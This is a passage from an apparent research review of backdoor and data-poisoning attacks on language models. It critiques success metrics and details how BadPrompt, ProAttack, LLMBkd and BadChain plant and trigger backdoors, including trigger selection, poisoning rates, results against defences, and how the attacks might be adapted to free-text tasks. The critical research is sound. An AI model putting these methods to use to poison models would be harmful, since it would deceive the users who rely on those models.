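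*Exact match* counts a success only if the whole output is identical to the target. It is easy to compute and requires no judgement, but it rejects a successful attack if the output contains one extra word. This is a serious problem with current models, which tend to add comments. *TransClean* (2026), a benchmark for extracting the actual translation from a model's output, distinguishes twelve kinds of clutter, including preambles, explanations, cultural notes and lists of alternative translations. An output containing any of these would fail exact match even if the attack had succeeded.

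*Presence of a target phrase* is a looser criterion. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) used it to test an attack meant to make a translation model render the German for "beef burger" as "fish burger". The researchers wrote 36 test inputs and checked by hand whether the exact phrase appeared, so a mistranslation as "burger with fish" would not count. An output would count if it contained the phrase but was otherwise nonsense, or if it mentioned the phrase only in a note about what not to write. Cheng and colleagues define attack success rate for generated text as how well the output matches or contains the preset answer. That definition allows both this criterion and exact match, so two studies could follow it and get very different figures from the same outputs.

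*BLEU* and *ROUGE* measure overlap with a reference text. BLEU is usually

$$\text{BLEU}=100\cdot B\cdot\left(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\right)^{1/4}$$

where $p_n$ is the share of the output's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and $B$ is a penalty for outputs that are too short. ROUGE is a family of scores. The version called ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed.

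Neither score is sensitive to which words matter. Suppose the reference translation is "He ordered a beef burger and a glass of water". A backdoored model writes "He ordered a fish burger and a glass of water". Nine of its ten words match, as do seven of nine pairs, five of eight triples and three of seven sequences of four, so its BLEU is about 66. A clean model writes "He asked for a beef burger with some water", which is a fair translation but shares no four-word sequence with the reference, so its BLEU is 0. ROUGE-L gives 0.90 to the wrong translation and about 0.53 to the right one. (Testers usually pool BLEU over many sentences, which avoids zeros but not the underlying problem.)

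If the reference is the attacker's target, as in Sun and colleagues' experiment, a high BLEU indicates success, but it is not a success rate. For example, a model might write the four-word target for 99 of 100 triggered sentences and an ordinary 20-word translation that shares nothing with the target for the other. The ASR by exact match is then 99%, but the pooled BLEU is about 91 because the one long miss adds so many unmatched word sequences. An attack BLEU of 90 may therefore mean that the attack almost never failed.

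Wan and colleagues instead measured how far the normal score, ROUGE-L or exact match depending on the task, fell when the trigger was present. This works for attacks meant only to cause errors, but it doesn't show which errors the model makes. It also requires an unpoisoned model as a control, because inserting a new name into a text can make the reference answer wrong. In one comparison, the unpoisoned model's score fell by 8.1 points for that reason, while the score of a model with two poisoned tasks fell by 10.6, so the backdoor added only 2.5 points.

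A *judge model* is a language model used to judge from the output whether the attack succeeded. Unlike word overlap, it can recognise a paraphrase and assess tone or harmfulness. Its verdict depends on which model is used and on its instructions, and may differ sharply from the result of a simpler test. For example, one of Kong and colleagues' attacks scored 100% by a rule-based check and 79% by a judge model.

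An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on what counts as success. In an invented example, a tester runs 100 triggered sentences through a backdoored translator. The attacker's phrase appears in 80 of the outputs, and 55 of those are otherwise accurate translations. Another 10 of the 80 are the same fixed target sentence, which contains the phrase but can't be an accurate translation of 10 inputs with different meanings.

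| Output | Number | Phrase present | Phrase present, rest accurate | Fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate apart from the attacker's phrase | 55 | success | success | failure |
| The fixed target sentence | 10 | success | failure | success |
| Faulty translation with the phrase in it | 15 | success | failure | failure |
| No phrase | 20 | failure | failure | failure |
| **ASR** | **100** | **80%** | **55%** | **10%** |

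The ASR is 80%, 55% or 10%, depending on what counts as success. The 80% matters to an attacker who only wants readers to see the phrase. An attacker who also wants the tampering to go unnoticed needs the rest of the translation to be good, so the relevant rate is 55%. The 10% is relevant only if the attacker planned to replace the whole translation. Researchers should choose the criterion before looking at the outputs, because otherwise they can easily settle on the most flattering one. The 55% takes the most work to measure, because a person or a judge model has to assess the accuracy of each translation.

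With a film-review classifier, all of these criteria give the same figure because the output is one word. *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* notes that classification has general metrics, clean accuracy and ASR, while other tasks have few. Clean performance also lacks a common metric outside classification. Cheng and colleagues list exact match and F1 (a measure of partial overlap) for question answering, BLEU for translation, ROUGE for summaries, and perplexity (how surprising a text is to a model) for general text. Lower is better for perplexity, and higher is better for the others. Researchers routinely average and compare results across classification datasets, but they can't do the same across these tasks.

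### Inherited datasets, models and baselines

The most direct explanation of the imbalance comes from Fendley and colleagues, who write that many attackers used sentiment analysis or classification tasks because many of the benchmarks for language models involve them. They add that the field took its terms and metrics from earlier work on classifiers, first of images and then of text.

The choice of model also mattered. The 2022 survey's table lists 22 attacks on text models. Fifteen were tested only on text classification, and at least 13 of those used BERT. BERT is an encoder, a kind of model that turns text into numbers for another component to use. With a small classifying layer on top, it can classify reviews very well, but it isn't built to write an answer or a translation. A researcher who started with BERT had therefore mostly ruled out open-ended generation before choosing an attack.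 The survey also lists 15 datasets for text classification, four for translation and one for question answering.

BERT and its relatives are also small enough to retrain many times, which is necessary for comparing several triggers and poisoning rates. Limited computing power probably kept many groups on small models, though few say so. Wan and colleagues do write that the best existing poisoning methods required too much computation for their models, the largest of which had 11 billion parameters, so they had to design a method that required less.

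Researchers then tested new attacks on the same tasks as established ones, because a new attack has to do better than earlier ones to be publishable, and the comparison is fair only on the same data and models. For example, Zhou and colleagues report that LLMBkd was tested on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and compared with four earlier attacks, whose triggers were an added sentence, rare words, a text style and a grammatical structure. But they list no baseline for several newer attacks, including one on models that process images and text.

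The pattern continued in 2025, when Kirci and Gursoy attacked an LSTM, BERT and two related models, using two collections of film reviews and one of hate speech. They adapted four well-known attacks and compared the results with BITE, an earlier clean-label method. The design was sensible for testing whether a better choice of examples improves existing attacks on classifiers, but it adds nothing to what is known about generation.

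Some researchers kept testing backdoors on classification even after moving to general-purpose language models. *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023) argues that earlier attacks assumed a model trained for one task, whereas a language model does whatever its prompt asks, so a backdoor should work with any reasonable prompt. The attacker in that study still chooses a classification task and a target class, and succeeds when the model outputs that class. The study measures generation, with scores such as BLEU, only to check that the backdoor has not damaged the model's other abilities.

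## BadPrompt, ProAttack and LLMBkd in experiments on classifiers

The papers that introduced BadPrompt, ProAttack and LLMBkd report attacks on classifiers only. Their appendices add victim models and settings, but no tests of translation, open-ended generation or multi-step reasoning. In 2025, ProAttack's designers published an extended version of their paper that also reports an attack on a model that summarises radiology reports. The survey by Das and colleagues is therefore right about the first ProAttack paper but not about the extended version.

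The victim models in the original papers date from 2018 to 2021 and have between 110 million and 1.3 billion parameters, so the success rates are weak evidence about current systems. The attack designs are still informative, because several of their steps only make sense if the victim model outputs a label.

### How BadPrompt chooses its triggers

In *BadPrompt*, Cai, Xu and colleagues (2022) attacked classifiers that use a continuous prompt, which consists of trained vectors that need not correspond to any words. These classifiers label a text by filling in a blank. For a film review, the classifier completes a short sentence about the film, and "great" counts as positive and "terrible" as negative. Such systems can learn from very little data, and Cai and colleagues used only 16 training examples per label.

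The attacker is a company that trains models for customers. A customer uploads a few labelled examples, and the company returns a working model with a backdoor in it. The company controls the whole training process, whereas Dai and Chen's attacker could only contribute data. It starts from a clean pretrained model and minimises the same objective as in the film-review attack, with $\theta$ covering both the prompt and the language model.

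Having so few examples makes the attack harder. If the attacker alters 10 of 32, the model has only 22 left to learn the real task from, and a badly chosen trigger can ruin its performance on that task. BadPrompt therefore looks for triggers that already make the model more likely to predict the target label and less likely to predict the others.

It begins by generating candidates. The attacker trains a clean model on the customer's data and takes the training examples that have the target label. He draws random combinations of words from them, feeds each combination to the clean model on its own, and keeps those that get the highest probability of the target label. Some of these also resemble texts with other labels, and training on them would lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. To find them, he computes for each candidate $\tau_i$

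$$\gamma_i=\cos\Big(h_i^{\tau},\ \frac{1}{|D_{nt}|}\sum_{x_j\in D_{nt}}h_j\Big)$$

Here $D_{nt}$ is the set of training examples with other labels, and $h_i^{\tau}$ and $h_j$ are the clean model's internal vectors for the candidate and for the example $x_j$. The cosine is near 1 if the candidate's vector points in nearly the same direction as the average vector of those examples. The attacker keeps the candidates with the lowest cosines, 20 of them in the main experiments, each three words long.

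A second stage is meant to choose the best candidate for each input. The probability of using candidate $i$ on input $j$ is

$$\alpha_i^{(j)}=\frac{\exp\big([e_i^{\tau};\,e_j]\cdot u\big)}{\sum_k\exp\big([e_k^{\tau};\,e_j]\cdot u\big)}$$

where $e_i^{\tau}$ and $e_j$ are vectors for the candidate and the input, the brackets join them end to end, and $u$ is a vector that training adjusts. A choice of one candidate out of 20 has no gradient, so during training the method uses a weighted blend of all 20 vectors instead.

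As written, this formula gives every input the same probabilities. If $u_1$ is the part of $u$ that multiplies the candidate and $u_2$ is the part that multiplies the input, the exponent is $e_i^{\tau}\cdot u_1+e_j\cdot u_2$. The second term is the same for every candidate, so it cancels out of the fraction. The program that Cai and colleagues ran may include a step that restores the dependence on the input.

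BadPrompt compares its full method with two variants that replace the second stage, one with a random candidate trigger and the other with the candidate that the clean model ranked first. On one set of film reviews, the attack success rate (ASR) was 82.0% with the random candidate, 72.0% with the top-ranked one and 97.1% with the full method. Learning clearly helped there, but the comparisons don't show whether it helped by matching triggers to individual reviews or by finding one or two candidates that work well on almost every review.

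### BadPrompt's results

Cai and colleagues tested the attack on five datasets. SST-2 and MR contain sentences from film reviews, and CR contains product reviews, all labelled positive or negative. SUBJ contains sentences labelled subjective or objective, and TREC contains questions labelled with one of six answer types, such as a person, a place or a number. The victim model was RoBERTa-large, with prompts learned by either DART or P-tuning.

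For comparison they adapted four older attacks, including the one by Kurita and colleagues. Another of the four, EP, changes the vector of a single trigger word. These are the results with DART, in per cent, from the appendix by Cai and colleagues:

| Dataset | Labels | Accuracy without attack | BadPrompt, clean accuracy | BadPrompt, ASR | EP, clean accuracy | EP, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
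| SST-2 | 2 | 93.5 | 92.0 | 97.1 | 51.3 | 100 |
| MR | 2 | 88.2 | 86.5 | 98.2 | 50.0 | 100 |
| CR | 2 | 91.8 | 90.6 | 94.6 | 49.6 | 99.6 |
| SUBJ | 2 | 90.7 | 90.3 | 97.3 | 50.0 | 100 |
| TREC | 6 | 87.1 | 85.5 | 89.4 | 16.0 | 100 |

BadPrompt achieved a far better result than EP, although EP has the higher ASR on every dataset. BadPrompt lowered accuracy by less than two points on each dataset. Cai and colleagues confirm that the models attacked with EP gave only the target label, so EP hardly produced a backdoor. A model that always gives the target label has an ASR of 100% but scores about 50% on a balanced two-label test.

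These are best-case figures, because Cai and colleagues tried different numbers of poisoned examples and reported the setting that worked best. They altered up to 10 of the 32 examples in the two-label datasets and between 6 and 30 of the 96 in TREC, so the poisoning rate could reach 31%. With DART, altering just two examples was enough for an ASR above 97% on MR, CR and SUBJ. The SST-2 result in the table used four altered examples.

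A more serious gap is that the paper reports no ASR for the unattacked model. The appendix table gives that model's accuracy but leaves its ASR blank. Cai and colleagues count only test inputs that the model classifies correctly without the trigger, which excludes its ordinary mistakes. However, they choose the triggers because a clean model takes them as strong evidence for the target label. Three words of praise at the end of a lukewarm review might change a clean model's answer too. Without the clean model's ASR, readers cannot tell how much of the 97.1% comes from the backdoor and how much from the words themselves.

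The TREC results are weak evidence of how more labels affect the attack. With DART, BadPrompt's ASR was lowest on TREC and varied more between runs. Cai and colleagues suggest that inputs with several different non-target labels are harder to tell apart from poisoned ones. With P-tuning, though, the paper's main text gives an ASR of 90.4% on TREC and its appendix gives 99.8%, apparently for the same experiment, and only the lower figure fits this explanation.

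The BadPrompt paper includes no experiment with a defence. In their list of limitations, Cai and colleagues name dialogue, summarisation and translation as tasks to attack in future. They also describe one of their three tasks there as "question answering", which could mislead a reader who goes straight to that page, because the task is TREC, in which the model labels questions rather than answering them.

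Follow-up and parallel work also tested attacks on classification. Cai and colleagues call theirs the first study of backdoor attacks on continuous prompts, but in the same year Du (2022), in *PPT*, described another attack through prompt tuning and reported an ASR of 99% on text classification. Mei, Li and colleagues (2023), in *NOTABLE*, object that BadPrompt requires customers to use the model exactly as delivered, since retraining is likely to remove the backdoor. They planted a backdoor deeper in the network, in the layers that process the whole text, and compared their attack with BadPrompt on film reviews, toxic tweets and yes-or-no questions, retraining on clean data before the test. Their attack did much better, but the question task was also a form of classification, with two possible answers.

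### ProAttack and its uneven results with few poisoned examples

*ProAttack* uses an ordinary natural-language prompt, such as a question about a review's sentiment, as its trigger. In *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack* (2023), the attacker adds one wording of the prompt to some training examples with the target label and a different wording to all the other examples, leaving every label correct. Because the first wording appears only with the target label during training, the model learns to give that label whenever it sees that wording.

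The attacker needs someone to use his wording later. Zhao Shuai, the first author of the extended version, describes a plausible way for this to happen in *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples*, a March 2026 news report by Help Net Security. People often copy published prompt templates, so a user could activate the backdoor without knowing it.

The 2023 experiments with full-sized training sets used SST-2, OLID (tweets labelled offensive or not) and AG's News (news items in four topics). The poisoning rates were high, at 14% of SST-2 (1,000 of 6,920 examples), 8% of OLID (1,000 of 11,915) and 7% of AG's News (9,000 of 128,000). A clean-label attacker can only use examples from the target class, so if the four news topics were equally common, the attacker changed the prompt on more than a quarter of the items in one topic. With BERT as the victim, the ASR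 was at least 99% on all three datasets, and accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed within a point of an unattacked model's. ProAttack also beat an earlier clean-label attack by 0.5 to 4.5 points.

A second set of experiments used between 32 and 96 training examples. It covered SST-2, OLID, MR, TREC and CoLA, in which the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. The victim models were BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet in their large versions, and GPT-Neo, which has 1.3 billion parameters and can write text, although here it only classified. The paper describes the attack success rate as nearly 100% across the board. That is true of most combinations at the number of poisoned examples that suited each one best. With other numbers the results jump about, as this selection shows (ASR in per cent):

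| Victim model and dataset | 2 poisoned examples | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 12.8 | 41.1 | 84.2 | 96.5 | 99.6 |
| RoBERTa, OLID | 43.9 | 40.6 | 34.3 | 68.2 | 91.2 |
| XLNet, OLID | 93.7 | 67.4 | 96.7 | 92.1 | 80.3 |
| XLNet, TREC | 35.6 | 37.7 | 48.3 | 97.5 | 100 |
| GPT-Neo, MR | 63.4 | 48.4 | 63.8 | 58.0 | 83.5 |

With BERT, the attack success rate (ASR) rises as more data is poisoned. With RoBERTa on OLID, it falls before it rises, and with XLNet on the same data, it is lower with ten poisoned examples than with two. The tables for these small training sets give no standard deviations, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of this. The paper's text also reports an ASR above 95% for GPT-Neo with six poisoned examples on four datasets, including MR, but its table gives 63.8% for MR. The table gives 97.4% for CoLA, so the text may name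 the wrong dataset.

Although six examples is a small number, six out of 32 is a poisoning rate of 19%, higher than any rate in the experiments with full-sized training sets.

The attack also lowers accuracy more here. On SST-2, RoBERTa scored 87.9% after clean training with a prompt and 74.3% after the attack. Without a prompt it scored 50.2%, which means that it had learned nothing from its 32 examples. The paper emphasises the comparison with models trained without a prompt, which makes the attack appear to improve accuracy. With ten poisoned examples, XLNet on SST-2 reached an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of 53.7%. A model that gave every input the target label, as EP's victims did, would have almost the same figures.

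ProAttack was tested against two defences on models with full-sized training sets. ONION deletes words that make a sentence look unnatural, and SCPD rewrites the whole sentence with a different grammatical structure. On SST-2 with the smaller BERT, ONION lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 75%. SCPD lowered it to 41% but also reduced clean accuracy by 16 points. On OLID, neither defence brought the ASR below 97%. A natural-looking prompt gives ONION little to delete, which fits its weak results on most of the datasets. With the larger BERT, however, ONION cut the ASR on AG's News from 99% to 55%.

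For the extended version, the team added two more defences, back-translation (translating a text into another language and back) and fine-pruning (removing parts of the network). Help Net Security reports that none of the four stopped the attack on every dataset. The team proposes training with LoRA, whose small matrices limit the model's capacity to learn the link between prompt and label. This lowered the ASR substantially and mostly preserved clean accuracy, but only with a small inner dimension, and the ASR rose again as the dimension grew.

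That result applies to training on poisoned data with LoRA from the start, and doesn't show that LoRA can remove an existing backdoor. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) describes evidence that backdoored models often keep responding to the trigger after LoRA training on a new task, while full fine-tuning can partly overwrite the backdoor.

### ProAttack on radiology reports

The extended version, published in the journal *Expert Systems with Applications* in 2025, includes a free-text task in which a model summarises radiology reports. According to *Sneakier way to induce AI models into giving wrong answers* (2025), an article from NTU, the team's university in Singapore, the triggers were everyday phrases that a person might use to request a summary. When given one of these prompts, the victim model wrongly replied "no treatment needed" 78 to 81% of the time. Help Net Security adds that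 the quality scores of its summaries stayed close to those of clean models.

So ProAttack has worked outside classification, with a harmful result. But the false reply is the same short phrase for every report, so the target is fixed, like a label. A summary that described each patient's scan in detail but left out the tumour would be a much harder target, because it would depend on the input.

Radiology may also be unusually convenient for a clean-label attack, which needs many training examples whose correct output is the target. Many scans find nothing wrong, and their reports could well share a stock conclusion. If the team poisoned such reports, it could have kept every summary correct, with the stock conclusion serving as the label. This is an inference from the team's target phrase, and the two articles do not describe the poisoned reports.

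The rate of 78 to 81% on summarisation is lower than ProAttack's results on most classifiers. That alone doesn't show that summarisation is harder to attack, because the data and the output also differ. A fair comparison would need the same victim model and the same number of poisoned examples on both tasks.

### LLMBkd

In LLMBkd, GPT-3.5 writes the poisoned examples, but the model under attack is a classifier (You, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023, *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries*). The attacker can add training examples but can't choose their labels, which others assign. The trigger is a writing style, such as that of the Bible, a tweet or a sports commentator.

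In LLMBkd, the attacker has a language model rewrite ordinary training texts in a chosen style, with content that fits the target label. If that label is "positive", a negative review is rewritten as a positive one, so the label is correct. To use the backdoor later, the attacker has a negative text rewritten in the same style. An older attack, StyleBkd, also used styles as triggers, but it required collecting texts in each style and training a model to imitate it. Wencong You and colleagues tried 14 styles with no such training.

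The attacker can also select the most useful poisoned examples. He trains a clean classifier of the same type as the victim, scores every rewritten text with it, and uses the texts with the lowest probability of the target label. As in Wan and colleagues' analysis of clean-label attacks, the model learns the most about the trigger from texts it gets wrong.

You and colleagues used four English datasets. SST-2, HSOL (offensive tweets) and ToxiGen (machine-written hate speech) have two labels each, and AG News has four. The main victim model was RoBERTa. At a poisoning rate of 1%, which on SST-2 means 69 examples, the attacks compared as follows. All of them keep the labels correct:

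| Attack | Trigger | ASR without selection | ASR with selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Rare character strings | 6.9% | 9.0% |
| StyleBkd | Biblical style, older rewriting model | 19.1% | 45.0% |
| Addsent | A fixed short sentence | 19.2% | 86.1% |
| SynBkd | A grammatical structure | 26.6% | 51.8% |
| LLMBkd | Biblical style, GPT-3.5 | 92.0% | 96.7% |

LLMBkd is far ahead when attackers don't select which examples to poison. Selection adds less than five points to LLMBkd but 67 points to Addsent, Dai and Chen's attack with correct labels. For some attacks, this choice therefore matters more than the trigger.

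With the Biblical style and selection, LLMBkd reached an attack success rate of at least 96% on every dataset against RoBERTa, BERT and XLNet, at a poisoning rate of 0.1% on AG News and 1% on the others. Clean accuracy hardly changed. The results depend heavily on the style. Without selection, the tweet style reached only 26.1% on SST-2. A style works as a trigger only if it stands out from the clean data. On ToxiGen, GPT-3.5's default style reached 50.3%, compared with 99.0% for the Biblical style. You et al. attribute this to the dataset, whose texts GPT-3 had written in much the same default style.

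To check whether the labels were correct, five graduate students judged the sentiment of 600 film-review texts, 100 from each source. The majority agreed with the intended label for 98 of the Biblical texts from LLMBkd and all 100 of its tweets, compared with 78 of the Biblical texts from StyleBkd and 97 of the original reviews. An earlier attempt with paid online workers had failed because their answers were barely better than chance even on the original reviews.

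Shen and colleagues found that rewriting text to add a style trigger can garble or reverse its sentiment. The students' judgements suggest that GPT-3.5's rewriting preserved it. The low result for tweets also suggests that rewriting by GPT-3.5 alone does not fool the classifier most of the time. However, the tables do not include an unattacked model's ASR on the Biblical texts, so it is unknown how much of the 96.7% is due to the backdoor.

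You et al. tested five existing defences and one of their own. Three of the existing defences examine inputs when the model is in use, and none lowered the ASR of the Biblical style by more than two points on any dataset. The other two, which filter the training data, lowered the ASR to about 56% on SST-2, and one of them lowered it to 18% on AG News, but neither had any effect on HSOL or ToxiGen. The new defence, REACT, adds examples in the attacker's style with a different label and retrains the model. It reduced the ASR to 51% on SST-2 and 5% on HSOL, but it can be used only after the defender has discovered the attack and knows which style to imitate.

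### Steps that need a set of labels

None of the three original papers describes a version of its attack for free text, so everything below except the radiology experiment is analysis rather than reported results.

BadPrompt depends most heavily on labels, which it uses to search for candidate triggers. It takes words from examples that have the target label, ranks them by the probability of that label, and discards those that resemble examples with other labels. In translation, almost no training sentence has the attacker's target as its correct output, so there would be almost no examples to take words from. The ranking could use the probability of a whole target sentence instead of a label, but a clean model would give an arbitrary sentence an extremely low probability after any three words, and small differences between such probabilities may have little to do with how good a trigger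 is. The filter would fail too, because nearly all the data would count as "other" and its average would not represent anything in particular.

Losing the filter could greatly reduce clean accuracy. When Cai and colleagues removed it on TREC, clean accuracy with DART fell from 85.5% to 68.1%. The second stage would carry over more easily, since it only needs a loss to minimise, and the loss can measure the distance from a sentence as well as from a label. Researchers had already learned continuous prompts for text generation by 2021, so such an attack would have prompts to target. A redesigned BadPrompt would need a new source of candidate triggers, and neither Cai and colleagues nor Mei and colleagues tested one.

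ProAttack uses a prompt as its trigger, which needs no redesign for models that write text. These models take prompts anyway, and the radiology experiment used ordinary requests for a summary. The method is tied to labels because its poisoned examples must all have the target as their correct output. An attacker can find such examples if a task has stock answers, as some medical and customer-service tasks do. For translation or mathematics, the attacker would have to write wrong outputs. The prompt could still serve as the trigger, but the attack would no longer be clean-label.

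LLMBkd's method of rewriting inputs in a given style works for any task, but the matching outputs may have to change too. The rewritten texts differ greatly from the originals. On a measure of similarity in meaning where identical texts score 1, the Biblical versions of SST-2 sentences scored 0.19, compared with 0.69 for StyleBkd and 0.81 for Addsent. A rewritten positive review can keep its label because it is still positive, but a rewritten English sentence would no longer match its old German translation. The attacker would need a new translation for every poisoned example, and if all of these were correct, they would only teach the model to translate Biblical English well.

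The style of an input also legitimately affects free-text output. A good translator renders Biblical English in old-fashioned German, and a good summariser may pick up some of the tone of its source. An evaluator would have to separate these normal effects from the attacker's by running the same inputs through an unattacked model.

For free-text outputs, the selection step would need a new score to replace the probability of the target label. The obvious substitute is a clean model's average loss per word on the output in the training example. But a low label probability usually means that the model has misread the input, whereas a high loss on free text can simply mean that the output is worded unusually. Selecting by loss might therefore collect odd phrasings instead of instructive mistakes. You et al. expect the principles of their attack to generalise, but write that it may perform differently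 on other tasks or languages. Their experiments cover sentiment, abuse and news topics, all in English.

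## BadChain and other experiments on reasoning tasks

BadChain (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) began as an attack on multi-step reasoning, unlike BadPrompt, ProAttack and LLMBkd. The researchers tested it on arithmetic, common-sense questions and letter puzzles. They also tested an older attack that had worked on film reviews, and it almost always failed on these tasks. This is unusually direct evidence on whether success on a classifier carries over to reasoning, although it concerns only one method. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly target models trained to write long reasoning before they answer, and the results are more mixed.

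### The inserted reasoning step

The attacker in BadChain controls the prompt but has no access to the model or its training data. The attacker might run a service that writes prompts for other people, or intercept a user's messages on their way to the model. The attack can therefore target commercial models, whose parameters outsiders can't see.

A chain-of-thought prompt contains several demonstrations, each with a question $q$, correct reasoning steps $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(M)}$ and an answer $a$. The attacker alters some of them as follows:

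$$[\,q,\ x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(M)},\ a\,]\ \longrightarrow\ [\,q\oplus\tau,\ x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(M)},\ x^{*},\ \tilde a\,]$$

To alter a demonstration, the BadChain attacker adds the trigger $\tau$ to its question, keeps the correct reasoning steps, inserts one more step $x^{*}$, and changes the answer to $\tilde a$, the result of that step. In an invented example, the question asks for a film's average score across five reviews. An ordinary demonstration adds the scores and divides by five to get 4. An altered one then multiplies that by 2.1 to get 8.4. If the user's question also contains the trigger, the model tends to copy this pattern, working out the right answer and then multiplying it. Without the trigger, the model stops at the right answer.

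The target answer is different for every question, which would normally make it harder to teach. BadChain makes this easier with one simple rule that the model applies to whatever answer it has just worked out.

Xiang and colleagues used two kinds of trigger, a meaningless string of characters and a rare phrase suggested by a language model. They tested both on six datasets, which cover three kinds of reasoning:

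| Dataset | Task | Form of the answer | Attacker's target | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School arithmetic in words | A number | The right answer times 2.1 | 1,319 |
| MATH | Competition algebra, the easiest three of five levels | A number | The right answer times 2.1 | 597 |
| ASDiv | School arithmetic in words | A number | The right answer times 2.1 | 2,096 |
| CSQA | Common-sense questions | One of five letters | The next letter | 1,221 |
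| StrategyQA | Questions that combine several facts | True or false | The opposite | 2,290 |
| Letter | Joining the last letters of four words | A string of letters | The same letters in reverse order | 1,000 |

CSQA and StrategyQA have closed answer sets, so testers score them like classification tasks, even though the model writes out its reasoning first. Only the other four datasets test whether the attack works when the answer isn't limited to a few options. None of the six requires a free-text final answer.

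### Two success rates

The four victim models, GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and Llama2, all date from 2023, so the percentages are history. Xiang and colleagues prompted each model in two ways. In standard chain-of-thought prompting, the model answers once. In self-consistency, it answers ten times and the most common answer counts. The averages below cover both ways of prompting, both triggers and all six datasets:

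| Victim model | Average ASR, as reported | Average rate of exact target answers (ASRt), calculated from the paper's results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97.0% | 83.1% |
| PaLM2 | 87.1% | 56.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.1% | 64.2% |
| Llama2 | 76.6% | 38.1% |

ASRt is the share of triggered questions to which the model gives exactly the attacker's target answer, so it depends on the model's ability as well as on the attack. ASR is meant to measure the attack alone. The paper's definition of ASR mentions both the target answer and the inserted step, but a rate that required both could not be higher than ASRt, and ASR is higher in every BadChain result in the main table. The figures are consistent with ASR counting the outputs in which the model carries out the inserted step, whether or not the rest of its working is right.

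If the right answer is 10, the target is 21. A response that mistakenly reaches 12 and multiplies it by 2.1 to get 25.2 counts towards ASR but not ASRt.

The gap between ASR and ASRt is widest for Llama2 on MATH. With the phrase trigger and standard chain-of-thought, the ASR was 89.1% but the ASRt was only 6.7%. Llama2 answered a sample of 119 problems, so it carried out the extra step in about 106 cases and reached the exact target in 8. With the same altered demonstrations but no trigger in the question, it solved only 28 of the 119, so in most of the 106 cases it was probably multiplying an answer that was already wrong.

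ASRt is the relevant measure for an attacker who needs a specific wrong answer. If any wrong answer will do, the attacker needs to know how far accuracy falls when the trigger is present, which neither rate measures. Llama2's accuracy on MATH can't have fallen far, because the model answered few questions correctly even without the trigger.

ASRt has a different problem on StrategyQA. The target is the opposite of the right answer, so every ordinary mistake counts as a successful attack. With the string trigger and standard prompting, GPT-4's ASRt was 80.4%, but it got 19.5% of the questions wrong without the trigger, so the backdoor accounts for about 61 points. GSM8K results don't need this correction, because a model would hardly ever be wrong by a factor of exactly 2.1.

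### Clean accuracy and the position of the trigger

Xiang and colleagues describe the loss of clean accuracy as negligible in most cases, but it was substantial on MATH. With standard prompting, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 59.6% to 42.6% with the string trigger and to 49.1% with the phrase trigger. Llama2's fell from 33.6% to 19.3% and 23.5%, respectively, while GPT-4 lost little more than two points. On GSM8K, the phrase trigger also lowered Llama2's accuracy by 19 points and PaLM2's by 12.

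These losses matter because a user may notice that the model has become worse at algebra. They may be partly due to how many demonstrations the attacker altered. For GPT-3.5 on MATH with the string trigger, the attacker altered all eight, so the prompt contained no ordinary example. But this can't be the full explanation, because the same model lost only about three points on GSM8K with all eight altered.

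Across all the experiments, the share of altered demonstrations ranged from three of seven to all eight of eight. Xiang and colleagues chose the share separately for each model, dataset and trigger, so the published averages describe an attack already tuned to its target. They also showed that an attacker could choose a good share by testing on 20 questions.

The attack can also depend heavily on where the trigger appears. In the main experiments, it came at the end of the question. Xiang and colleagues then moved it to the middle or the beginning of the user's question, left the demonstrations as they were, and tested GPT-4 on 100 questions from each dataset:

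| Dataset | ASR, end (main experiment) | ASR, middle | ASR, beginning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| ASDiv | 95.6% | 17.0% | 27.0% |
| MATH | 82.4% | 46.0% | 75.0% |
| CSQA | 99.6% | 99.0% | 100% |
| StrategyQA | 99.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Letter | 92.6% | 91.0% | 91.0% |

On school arithmetic, GPT-4 had apparently learned to respond to the trigger only in the position it had in the demonstrations. The trigger's position didn't matter on either dataset with a closed answer set, but it didn't matter on Letter either, so the form of the answer doesn't explain the difference. An attacker who controls the entire prompt can always put the trigger at the end, so the weakness matters more if the attacker relies on users to include it, for example by copying a phrase.

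### An attack that worked on sentiment but not on reasoning

The older attack comes from *DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The attacker adds a trigger to some of a sentiment classifier's demonstrations and labels them "positive". The evaluation used film reviews from SST-2, with 16 demonstrations in each prompt.

The attack worked well on GPT-4 when all 16 reviews were originally negative and the attacker altered eight. GPT-4 then labelled 89% of triggered reviews positive with a rare-word trigger and 97% with a sentence trigger, while GPT-3.5 reached only 30% and 22%. When the 16 reviews came from both classes, GPT-4's rates fell to 11% and 38%. A likely reason is that some reviews without the trigger were then also labelled "positive", so the trigger was no longer the only feature associated with that label.

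Xiang and colleagues adapted this attack to their six datasets. They added the trigger to the question and changed the final answer as in BadChain, but left out the extra reasoning step. One version kept the correct reasoning in the demonstrations, and the other had no reasoning. The ASR never exceeded 18.3% in the 48 results, which covered four models, six datasets and both versions. On GSM8K with GPT-4, the ASR was 4.8% with reasoning and 0% without it, compared with 97.0% for BadChain. Altering more demonstrations did not help.

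The adapted attack had an ASR of zero on StrategyQA for every model. ASR is a slightly unfair measure here, because the attack's demonstrations contain no extra step for a model to carry out. The attack's ASRt reached 42.4% on PaLM2, but PaLM2 also answered 39.4% of the untriggered questions wrongly, so the trigger had almost no effect and the attack failed.

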